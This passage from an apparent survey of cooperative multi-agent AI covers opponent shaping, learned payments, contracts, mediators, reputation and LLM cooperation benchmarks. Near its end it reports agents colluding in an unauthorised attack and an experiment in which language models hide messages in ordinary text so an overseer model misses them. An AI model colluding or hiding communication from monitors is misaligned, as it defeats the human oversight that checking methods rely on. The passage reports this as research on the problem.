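Meulemans and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. When two shapers met, extortion policies trained against naive learners turned into cooperative ones. In groups containing both shapers and naive learners, the shapers learned to cooperate even if they began by always defecting. Groups of shapers alone couldn't escape mutual defection, because no agent could observe how the others learned from its behaviour. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that differences in learning speed could also determine whether populations of gradient learners ended in unconditional defection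 or nearly optimal cooperation.

LOLA succeeds for the same reason. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy. After one simulated step, this learner still resembles the real co-player, so the LOLA agent is responding partly to another extortioner. After 20 steps, the resemblance is gone. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents looking 20 steps ahead got low returns because each tried to extort the other. A new naive learner trained against one of these agents learned to cooperate on unfair terms. Looking further ahead makes LOLA less short-sighted but, on its own, removes the reason to cooperate.

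### A mixed pool of co-players

These methods divide agents into naive learners, which update often, and shapers, which update rarely. Rival firms would have no obvious way to agree on whose agent takes which role. Weis and colleagues removed the division by using agents that can fill both roles. Each agent is a recurrent network that reads the whole game so far. It adapts to its co-player within a game through in-context learning, and training changes its weights between games.

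The game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used throughout, but with 2 added to each, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round and mutual defection gives 0. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent had to infer which kind of co-player it had from the co-player's moves.

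Weis and colleagues trained each agent to maximise its own reward, using either A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, or predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a game. A PPI agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours actions that lead to higher returns. Its network first learned from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.

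Agents trained with either algorithm came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs. Weis and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time:

- **Uncertainty about the co-player.** Each agent learned at the start of a game whether it faced another learner and, if not, the exact probabilities of the fixed strategy. The agents ended in mutual defection.
- **The fixed strategies.** Each agent trained only against another learner. These agents ended in mutual defection too.

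In the first case, an agent no longer has to adapt during the game, so its co-player gains nothing by trying to influence it. In the second, the agent never meets the variety that would teach it to adapt. The second test doesn't fully isolate the effect of this missing variety for PPI, because Weis and colleagues also replaced the games in its initial training with sequences of random moves. But A2C, which had no such initial training, also failed.

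They also built the mechanism in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its co-player and switch to the best response within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. The extortioner earned about 0.9 per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. PPI agents moved to cooperation, both within games and from one game to the next. A2C agents also moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later went back to defecting.

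This approach partly answers the objection that nobody can shape an agent whose weights are frozen. If the agent adapts in context, a co-player can influence it during a single game without needing access to its parameters or another training update. The influence lasts only as long as the context, but that was long enough in a game of 100 rounds.

Weis and colleagues found that cooperation ended when agents knew their co-player, which raises doubts about proposals that rely on identity and reputation. But the experiment revealed a fixed opponent's entire policy, which is far more than a name or a track record, and the agents couldn't carry a reputation from one game to another.

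### Training language models to reciprocate

Weis and colleagues suggest that their result could carry over to large language models, which already learn in context and have trained on varied human behaviour. Experiments by Piche and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Their models had both properties, but training on their own rewards still made them greedy, even when they sometimes played against earlier versions of themselves. The variety in their original training data did not make up for the lack of varied co-players. The games also lasted only ten rounds, which left the models less time to influence their co-players.

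Piche and colleagues therefore changed the learning rule. LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. They adapted *Advantage Alignment*, a method by Duque and colleagues that assumes a co-player favours actions with a high value to itself. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is for an agent than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to agent 1's advantage, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

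$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k\right) A^2_t,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the action's advantage to the co-player, $k$ now counts earlier rounds, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. The sum is positive if agent 1 has recently done well. Suppose an action costs agent 1 an advantage of 1 and gives the co-player 2, and let $\beta\gamma = 0.5$. If the sum is +2, the total is $-1 + 0.5 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 1$, so training reinforces the generous action. If the sum is −2, the total is −3 and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous when things have gone well and harsh when they haven't.

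In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained this way averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3 against itself. In the other two games, it had these average payoffs per round, with its own payoff first:

| Co-player | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| A greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| An unconditional cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

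Piche and colleagues note that 109.8 is about 86 per cent of the maximum. But two greedy agents get 82.5 each, so the model achieved only about 61 per cent of the possible gain from cooperating. In Trust-and-Split, the share of the possible gain is about 63 per cent.

The model resists exploitation well. Against a greedy agent, it scores only 0.5 less in Split No-Comm and 1.3 less in Trust-and-Split than a greedy agent would in its place. An unconditional cooperator gets only 68.3 and 17.5 against the same opponent. A principal has little reason to send a greedy agent against this model, since that agent would get 86.5 instead of 109.8 in Split No-Comm and 30.0 instead of 41.6 in Trust-and-Split. When Piche and colleagues froze the model and trained a selfish agent against it in Trust-and-Split, the selfish agent learned to cooperate. But the model exploits unconditional cooperators, as the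 last row shows.

The training isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. Training another model, Olmo3 7B, with the same settings failed in all three runs, and after about 400 steps the model was producing malformed output. Telling an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two splitting games.

### Shapers that exploit language models

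Garcia Segura and colleagues tested what a shaper does to a naive learner when both are language models. They used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and adapted Shaper to use a short written summary of earlier play as its memory. The two agents played episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated after each episode, and the shaper only after every five.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners each ended up with 1.00 per round. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper got 3.96 and the naive learner got 0.10. The shaper started out fairly cooperative, then reduced its cooperation in stages while the other agent went on cooperating. The result was almost the same when the naive learner was initially more inclined to cooperate, and when it was less inclined. In Chicken, the shaper went straight early in training and forced the other agent to swerve. The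 shaper got 2.98 and the other agent got 1.01.

The naive learner's payoff of 0.10 is lower than it would get under ordinary extortion. Defecting in every round would have guaranteed it at least 1.00, so it had failed to learn its best response. But in Foerster and colleagues' experiment, playing against a LOLA agent raised an independent learner's payoff from −1.99 to −1.54. Shaping can therefore help or harm a naive agent, depending partly on how well it learns.

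A shaper helped both agents when their interests agreed. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hares, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, every pair hunted stag and both agents got about 3.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper and a naive learner both cooperated only when Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards to be highest for mutual cooperation. When the shaper was rewarded with the sum of both payoffs instead, it cooperated while the naive learner defected.

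These experiments used one small model and gave the agents only two moves. Each experiment paired a shaper with a naive learner, so they don't test whether two language-model shapers would push each other towards cooperation.

### Larger games and larger groups

Meulemans and colleagues tested agents in a two-player version of Cleanup where each agent can also fire a beam that temporarily freezes the other. Agents trained with COALA-PG against both naive learners and each other shared the cleaning more fairly and fired the beam less than agents trained with earlier methods. COALA-PG agents trained only against naive learners made those learners do more of the cleaning. Even so, the naive learners earned more than they did with shapers trained by the other methods, because the river was cleaner and there were more apples.

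Other attempts are less encouraging. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method that targets a co-player's beliefs instead of its parameters. The method could improve behaviour in controlled mixed-motive games, but in richer games with hidden roles it was sensitive to the quality of the critic and the size of the gradients.

Most experiments have only two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends Advantage Alignment to larger groups by adding one shaping term for each co-player, and presents the method as suitable for complex environments. However, an agent may have less influence over each co-player's learning in a larger group. In Meulemans and colleagues' training setup, the shaper plays in every game from which the naive learner learns. If a deployed agent takes part in only 1 per cent of the interactions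 on which a rival developer trains its next model, it can expect only a small share of the benefit from teaching that model to cooperate.

### Whether the designer is a central trainer

The methods differ in how much they need to know about co-players:

| Method | During training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters (or an estimate), payoffs and learning rule | The same, because the agent is still learning |
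| Mixed pool of Weis and colleagues | Only what the agent observes | Only what the agent observes |
| Advantage Alignment | Co-players' advantages, which depend on their rewards | Only what the agent observes |
| DUOS | Co-players' policies and, in self-play, their returns | Only the agent's own experience and payoffs |

Piche and colleagues acknowledge that their training method centralises reward information. Two firms could use the method together only if they shared this information, and each could gain by misreporting its own rewards.

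DUOS goes further towards a global reward. Lee and colleagues started its training with 40 per cent self-play, 40 per cent naive learners, and 10 per cent each of near-constant cooperators and defectors. In self-play, they gave each agent the average of their two returns. Because this reward is shared, DUOS's high self-play scores are weak evidence that purely selfish training leads to cooperation.

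Weis and colleagues avoid both problems, since every agent learns from its own reward and sees only the moves in its own games. Their designer still decided that half the games would be against fixed strategies, and how varied those strategies would be. So the training conditions were centrally planned, though the agents' goals were not. A firm could generate the fixed strategies by itself. For the other half, it needs a second learner, which it could get in two ways.

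The firm could train both learners itself. Its agent would then have to cooperate with a rival's agent that it had not trained with, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether it could. Weis and colleagues trained their learners with each other, and Piche and colleagues measured self-play by pairing each agent with a copy from the same training run.

Alternatively, two firms could let their agents train against each other in a shared simulator. They would have to agree on the game and the mix of opponents, but could keep their weights and rewards private. This requires much less of them than a global reward does, though either firm might secretly train its agent to exploit the other's. The A2C extortioner earned 1.25 per round, more than the 1 from mutual cooperation, but its opponent had trained only on fixed strategies. To find out whether a finished agent from the mixed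 pool is safe to deploy, researchers would have to freeze it and train a selfish agent against it, as Piche and colleagues did with theirs.

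## Payments, contracts and reputation between agents

Opponent shaping works only through an agent's moves, without changing the game's payoffs. Agents can also change the game itself by paying each other, signing contracts, handing their decisions to a third party or keeping records of past conduct. Each agent can then cooperate while pursuing its own reward, provided that something makes the payments, contracts and records reliable.

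### What a payment has to cover

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its co-player's by 2, whatever the co-player does. If A promises to pay B $x$ for cooperating, B gains $x - 1$ by accepting and A gains $2 - x$, so any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both better off. For example, if A pays 1.5 and keeps defecting, each ends up with −1.5 instead of the −2 they get when both defect.

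That is only half of the possible gain, because nobody has paid A to cooperate. If B makes A the same offer, the payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **A defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does. When both cooperate, the two payments cancel out.

The promises have to be binding. Once B has cooperated, A would be 1.5 better off keeping the money, and B will defect if it expects A to do so. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) point out in *Get It in Writing* that *gifting*, where agents may hand over some of their reward but haven't promised to, doesn't change a game's Nash equilibria.

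Even when promises to pay are binding, players may still try to pay less. If both players offer 1.5, A can cut its offer to 1.1, and B will still cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a stronger result from Jackson and Wilkie (2005), who showed that unilateral commitments to pay do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Some later proposals therefore require the players to accept the terms before they take effect.

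### Learning what to pay

Yang and colleagues wanted agents to discover useful payments by themselves. Their algorithm, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent two separate parts. The policy chooses moves, as usual. The *incentive function*, a neural network with parameters $\eta_i$, takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions, and outputs a reward for each of them between 0 and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

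1. The agents play an episode. Agent $j$ receives its reward from the environment plus whatever the others give it:
$$r_j = r_j^{\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} r_{\eta_i}^{\,j}(o_i, a_{-i}).$$
2. Each agent updates its policy parameters from $\theta_j$ to $\hat\theta_j$ with an ordinary policy-gradient step on this total.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own environmental return in the new episode, minus a cost for the rewards it gave in the old one.

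To carry out the last step, an agent has to work out how different incentives would have changed the new episode. The incentives affect the recipient's return, the return affects its policy update, and the updated policy affects what happens next. The gradient follows this chain:

$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat\theta_j\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i.$$

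The first factor measures how agent $i$'s incentives change agent $j$'s new policy, and the second measures how that change affects agent $i$'s return. LOLA also differentiates through a co-player's learning step, but it uses a predicted step, whereas LIO uses the step after the recipient has taken it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the gradient makes A raise the reward it gives B for cooperating and lower the reward it gives B for defecting. Both change at the same rate, in proportion to the 2 that A gains when B cooperates. The gap between the two rewards therefore widens until it passes 1 and B starts to cooperate more. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation, but the proof leaves out the cost of giving rewards.

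That cost can keep A from learning to pay for cooperation. Suppose B cooperates half the time and has a step size of 0.1. If A raises its payment for cooperation by 1, B's probability of cooperating rises by 0.1 after the next update, which is worth 0.2 to A. But the raise costs A 0.5 in the current episode, so A cuts the payment instead, even though A would be 0.9 better off if B always cooperated for 1.1 per round. Yang and colleagues found that too high a cost drove incentives to zero before either agent could learn their effect. They set the cost to zero in the prisoner's dilemma and to a ten-thousandth of the reward in Cleanup. In the Escape Room they charged the full cost, but applied it with a tenth of the learning rate they used for the benefits.

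A simpler design would add "give a reward" to an agent's list of actions and train it in the ordinary way. Suppose an agent in the Escape Room gives its partner a reward of 2 for pulling the lever. The giver's reward drops by 2 immediately, but the partner pulls the lever more often only in later episodes, after many updates. Ordinary training credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, so it treats giving as a pure loss.

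### What the agents learned

Over 20 runs of the Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible joint return, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three. Some agents settled on pulling the lever and others on leaving. The lever-pullers received rewards for pulling it and almost nothing for other actions. When Yang and colleagues gave ordinary policy-gradient agents an action for rewarding other agents, they sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. LOLA agents with the same action were similarly unreliable.

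In five runs on each of two small Cleanup maps, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their joint return approached that of a single controller trained on the sum of the rewards, and was well above the returns of agents with a give-reward action and of agents with built-in guilt. The comparison somewhat favors LIO, because the agents with a give-reward action had the full amount of their gifts deducted from their own rewards.

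Yang and colleagues also tested which actions the apple-collector rewarded. They paired it with scripted agents, including one that cleaned the river and another that fired its cleaning beam but missed. For much of training, the collector gave far more reward to the agent that cleaned. Later it began rewarding misses too, probably because its regular partner no longer missed, so it had stopped seeing examples of misses. An agent that learns from experience what to reward can therefore become less accurate once its partner behaves as intended.

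In the prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents came close to mutual cooperation, with a joint reward near −2 over 20 runs. But when one LIO agent faced an ordinary learner, the learner came to cooperate while the LIO agent defected, and the joint reward was near −3. Excluding incentive payments, the LIO agent got about 0 and the learner about −3.

### Payments that a recipient cannot refuse

Whether the recipient's principal lost anything depends on what the payment was. If it had been money, any amount above 1 would have left the principal better off than the −2 from mutual defection. In this experiment, it was only a number added to the recipient's training signal, and the payer gave up nothing to provide it. A principal whose agent learned from such numbers would get −3 and no money to offset it.

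LIO agents can't reject an incentive. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives, depending on how the giver behaves, and warn that agents could misuse incentive functions to exploit others. A principal can protect itself by letting its agent count only payments that the principal can spend. The payer then bears a real cost, and learning to pay becomes harder, as the step-size example shows.

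LIO also assumes that the giver can model how the recipient learns. The decentralised version estimates a co-player's policy from its behaviour and solved both Escape Room games, though more slowly. It still needs to know the co-player's observations and rewards, and that the co-player learns by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues argue that anyone able to pay sensibly must know these things. That seems too strong. A customer can offer a shop a price without knowing its profit margin or how it trains its staff, because the shop can decline. A language model with frozen weights has no learning step for LIO to influence, but it can read and accept an offer.

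The right payment also depends on the scale of the rewards. If all payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma grow tenfold, an agent gives up 10 by cooperating, and LIO's maximum payment of 3 no longer makes up for it. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that LIO agents cooperated well under the original payoffs but less well after rescaling, even though the game was still a prisoner's dilemma.

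Their alternative, DRIVE, calculates payments from differences between the agents' rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one, and both agents adjust their rewards by the difference. If A keeps defecting against a cooperating B, A reports 0 and B replies with −3. This swaps their payoffs, leaving A with −3 and B with 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does, and multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change that.

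Altmann and colleagues trained each method 20 times while the rewards grew, shrank, jumped or oscillated. DRIVE kept agents cooperating throughout, except that cooperation dipped temporarily when oscillating rewards came close to zero. LIO kept agents cooperating in a four-player Coin Game, but they cooperated much less elsewhere. However, DRIVE relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a defector can avoid the penalty for a while by staying silent, and that false replies can penalise agents that did nothing wrong. A self-interested principal would also have to accept an agent whose gains from defecting go to the other side.

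### Contracts

Contracts deal with the problem of refusal directly. In Christoffersen and colleagues' design, one agent proposes a contract before play begins. The contract specifies how much reward the agents transfer to each other for each combination of state and actions, and may include a payment on signing. The transfers always add up to zero. The contract applies only if every agent accepts it; otherwise, they play the original game. Agents that sign can still choose any action, but their rewards now include the transfers.

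Their example for the prisoner's dilemma is a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The contract produces the same payoffs as the two promises of 1.5. Both players accept it because each gets −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts and everyone observes the whole state, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the agents' joint return. The result depends on the contracting procedure. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues study, it is still an equilibrium for all agents to reject every contract and always defect, because one agent's acceptance changes nothing if the others refuse.

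The proof also shows that the proposer can set the signing payment so high that the others are no better off than without a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could charge B 1 for signing, which leaves A with 0 and B with −2. In the Escape Room, the proposer could keep the whole gain of 9. The coco value would split the gain equally in both games, but this procedure doesn't make the proposer choose that split.

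In Cleanup, an agent can offer another agent a fixed amount for each polluted square it cleans. An agent would refuse a contract that only obliged it to clean, because it would be working for nothing. Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents with contracts. They report that in games such as Cleanup and Harvest, their method came close to or beat a single controller maximising joint reward. A perfect controller can't be beaten, so where the method did better, the controller evidently hadn't finished learning in the training time available.

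In these experiments an agent can't break a contract, because the software changes its reward automatically. In practice, someone has to find out who defected and collect the fine. Suppose the enforcer catches a defection with probability $d$ and wrongly fines a cooperator with probability $e$. The fine $f$ then deters defection only if

$$f\,(d - e) > 1.$$

If an agent gains 1 by defecting and detection is perfect, a fine just above 1 is enough to deter it. If the enforcer catches only half of all defections and wrongly fines one cooperator in ten, the fine must exceed 2.5. That may be more than an agent has available, so the parties would need to pay deposits in advance.

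### Mediators

A *mediator* makes cooperation possible without transferring any money. Each agent can either act for itself or let the mediator act for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator announces that it will cooperate if both players delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with other payoffs. With the ones used here, the game becomes:

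| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| **A delegates** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better by 1 if B delegates too. A mediator can also solve the Escape Room. If both agents delegate, the mediator picks one at random to pull the lever, so each has an expected payoff of 4.5. If only one delegates, the mediator keeps that agent where it is.

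Ivanov and colleagues train the mediator alongside the agents, for games in which nobody knows the best plan beforehand. They found that a mediator trained only to maximise welfare may drive agents away. Suppose three players can each contribute 1 to a fund that pays every player 0.6 for each contribution. If all three contribute, each gains 0.8. If only two delegate, the mediator can still gain 0.2 for each of them by contributing, but the third player gets 1.2 for doing nothing. Each player would therefore prefer to be the one that stays out. To prevent this, the mediator has to withhold the contributions unless all three delegate, even though the remaining two then forgo 0.2 each. Ivanov and colleagues add constraints to the mediator's training to give agents a reason to delegate.

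They also vary how long an agent stays committed once it delegates. A longer commitment gives the mediator more power to raise welfare, because agents can't leave as soon as they see a chance to exploit the others. It also requires a principal to trust the mediator for longer.

### Reputation when partners change

Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation without a contract or mediator, but the agents have to meet again and recognise each other. If partners change every round, a record of each agent's past behaviour can replace a shared history.

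A simple record of an agent's moves can mislead. Suppose B defects against a cooperator, and C defects against B as punishment. C's record now contains a defection. If D sees only this record and punishes C, punishment can spread through a population in which only B did anything wrong.

Tewolde and colleagues describe a rule called *standing* that avoids this. Every agent starts out "good" and becomes "bad" only by failing to cooperate with a good partner. Good agents cooperate with each other and defect against bad ones, so C stays good after punishing B. To apply the rule, an agent needs to know about its partner's earlier partners, and about those agents' earlier partners. A bad label is also permanent in this version. An agent that makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds has a 63 per cent chance of losing its good standing within 100 rounds with good partners. A practical system would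 need to let agents regain good standing.

Reputation works only if agents can't easily change their names. An agent that defects against cooperators and then returns as a newcomer gets 0 in every round, instead of the −1 it would get by cooperating. To deter this, either taking a new identity must reduce an agent's payoff by more than 1, or newcomers must prove themselves first. Suppose a newcomer has to cooperate for one round while its partner defects. An agent that repeatedly changes names then gets −3 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of −1.5, which is worse than the −1 it would get by keeping a good name. This rule also makes honest newcomers lose 2 in their first round.

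### The same mechanisms with language models

In April 2026, CoopEval compared all four mechanisms using language models. Tewolde and colleagues chose four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma, with 3 added to each payoff used here;
- a three-player public goods game, in which the players' contributions grow by half and everyone shares the result equally;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5 and each gains by slightly undercutting the other;
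- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money and the other whether to share the returns.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In the repetition and reputation conditions, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. In the contract and mediator conditions, each model proposed a contract or mediator, the models voted, and all then played under the winning proposal.

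In the table, 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the middle column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated what happens when users gradually switch to the models that earned the most. The last column converts the prisoner's dilemma results to the payoffs used here.

| Mechanism | Average score, all four games | Score after users switch | Prisoner's dilemma, average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
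| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | −1.90 |
| Reputation, including partners' records | 0.23 | not measured | −1.64 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not measured | −1.59 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | −1.23 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 | −1.17 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 | −1.16 |

Without a mechanism, almost every model defected consistently. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. With contracts, mediators or repetition, competition between models supported cooperation instead of threatening it, because the models that cooperated under these rules also earned more. This is good evidence that the mechanisms can pass the deployment test, at least when users choose among existing models, but Tewolde and colleagues didn't train any model to exploit the rules.

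Reputation did much worse than theory predicts. The extra information about partners' partners lowered the score, although it should help agents tell punishment from exploitation. Models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all models except the Gemini ones defected in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds, which gave many agents a bad record from the start. Models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round.

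The models were better at designing rules. In all but two games, at least one proposed contract or mediator won every participant's approval in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models achieved this only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. Weaker models had more trouble delegating, which explains much of the initial lead of contracts over mediators. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with a mediator, while both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85.

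Some principals can lose even when the average payoff is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. These averages are very uncertain because there were so few repetitions. But contracts can move payoffs in any direction, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under them. An agent that signs bad contracts can be exploited even when every contract is voluntary and perfectly enforced.

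### What agents would need outside a simulation

CoopEval's software recorded every move, identified every player and carried out every agreement. Outside a simulation, something else has to do this work:

| Mechanism | What has to be reliable |
|---|---|
| Payment or contract | Evidence of what each agent did, and a way to collect money from an unwilling party |
| Mediator | Authority to act for the agents, and proof that it follows its announced plan |
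| Repetition | A way to recognise the same co-player, and a good chance of meeting it again |
| Reputation | Lasting identities, and records that agents can't forge or escape |

As of 2026, agents can make offers and send money through A2A and the protocol for agent payments, but a contract also needs someone to establish whether the other side has delivered. In its 2026 funding call, Schmidt Sciences notes that protocols such as A2A tend to put usefulness ahead of security, and lists most of the missing infrastructure for agent payments, contracts and reputation as research problems.

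An agent's identity is hard to establish because developers can copy, modify and merge agents. If a firm retrains an agent with a good reputation, the old record may no longer predict its behaviour. If the firm makes a thousand copies, they can vouch for each other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Schmidt Sciences therefore asks for identities that their issuers can update and revoke. One way to limit the damage is to attach the reputation to the principal instead of the agent, since a firm can't copy itself or change its name as easily.

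Verification can conflict with secrecy. A principal may want to prove that its agent is authorized to spend $500 without revealing how much more it would pay. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without disclosing the information behind it, could help, and the call lists them as a research direction. It also asks how agents could make credible commitments without a third party to enforce them. One proposal is for an agent to delegate a decision to a simpler program whose code the other side can check. This resembles the program games of Conitzer and Oesterheld, except that only the small program has to be open to inspection, not the whole model.

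Principals can already use ordinary contracts and courts for larger deals. These are too slow for thousands of small transactions between agents, and resolving a dispute would cost far more than the amount at stake. Platforms that hold payments until delivery are a more likely solution, at least at first.

### Whether an enforcer is a central authority again

If courts or platforms have to enforce the agreements, these proposals may only replace a central trainer with another central authority. Self-interested parties who would refuse a central trainer might refuse that authority too.

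The enforcer needs some central power, but much less than a trainer. To enforce the contract in the prisoner's dilemma, it must see who defected and transfer 1.5. It doesn't need access to anyone's weights, training data or reward function, and it doesn't have to decide how much one principal's gain counts against another's loss. Unlike a global reward, the contract lets each principal keep training its agent for its own return and compare the terms with what it would get by refusing.

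A platform that enforces contracts can still abuse its position. In the prisoner's dilemma, an enforceable contract raises each player's payoff by 1 per round, so a platform with no competitors could charge each player nearly that much. It could also favour some customers in disputes. Competition between platforms would limit the fees, but reputations are most useful when everyone consults the same records, which favours a single large platform.

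Repetition avoids the problem, and in CoopEval it did almost as well as contracts once users had switched to the better models. It works best for agents that deal with each other often. For strangers who meet once, or large groups in which nobody can tell who defected, some form of enforcement is hard to avoid. Cryptographic commitments might reduce the need to trust a third party. Although they can guarantee payment once a program registers a delivery, they can't establish by themselves whether the goods arrived undamaged.

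The objection is strongest in conflicts between governments. Two states may have no court that both would obey and no platform that could hold a large enough deposit. But they deal with each other repeatedly, so reciprocity can still support some agreements if each side can observe what the other does. However, a single irreversible act, such as a surprise attack, leaves little opportunity to reciprocate.

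## When cooperation between agents harms others

Cooperative AI aims to raise joint welfare, but that term doesn't specify whose welfare counts. So far, the only people with a stake in the games have been the agents' principals. Agents often act where other people also have something to lose, and a group of agents can gain at those people's expense.

### Two sellers and ten buyers

Suppose sellers A and B offer similar products that cost 1 each to make. Each seller can charge 3 or 2, and each of ten buyers wants at most one unit. If both charge 2, each sells 5 units. If both charge 3, each sells 3 units and four buyers go without. If only one charges 2, it sells 7 units and the other sells 2. Their profits are:

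| | B charges 3 | B charges 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 3** | 6, 6 | 4, 7 |
| **A charges 2** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Each profit is 7 more than the matching payoff in the prisoner's dilemma used so far, so charging 3 is cooperation and charging 2 is defection. Cooperation raises the sellers' joint profit from 10 to 12. The six people who still buy pay 1 more each. The other four no longer buy, so each loses the difference between what the product was worth to them and the price of 2. That loss averages 0.5 if their valuations are spread evenly between 2 and 3. The buyers therefore lose 8 in total, four times what the sellers gain.

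Moving from the low price to the high one is a Pareto improvement if we count only A and B, but not if we also count the buyers. The remedies for the prisoner's dilemma work just as well for these sellers. Tit-for-tat can sustain the high price, and a mediator that set that price for both sellers would be running a cartel.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures between agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' goals agree. When people want cooperation, the failure is miscoordination if the agents share a goal, or conflict if their goals differ. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, such as between agents that are meant to compete.

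Someone has to decide whom the market should serve before calling either outcome a failure, because the payoffs of sellers A and B don't settle that. If only the sellers matter, charging 2 is a conflict, because both could earn more, but if the buyers matter too, charging 3 is collusion.

The labels also help predict how better AI will affect each problem. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they come from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents act on those incentives more effectively.

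Familiar ideas of collusion fit AI agents badly. People usually collude secretly and on purpose, but a simple pricing program may have no intentions. Lawyers distinguish explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they don't. Two programs can also coordinate without exchanging messages because they share a common origin. Hammond and colleagues even use the term for cases where the agents' interests don't conflict, if the agents together achieve something people don't want. METR reported in August 2026 that agents run by a single operator had coordinated in an attack that nobody had authorised.

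Unwanted cooperation is a particular problem for safety methods in which one AI system checks another, because these methods fail if the two systems work together. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024) in which one model tried to send another a message hidden in ordinary text while an equally capable overseer model looked for it. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 18 per cent of the time, while the older GPT-2 showed no such ability. Success rates rose when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

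### Skills that serve both promises and threats

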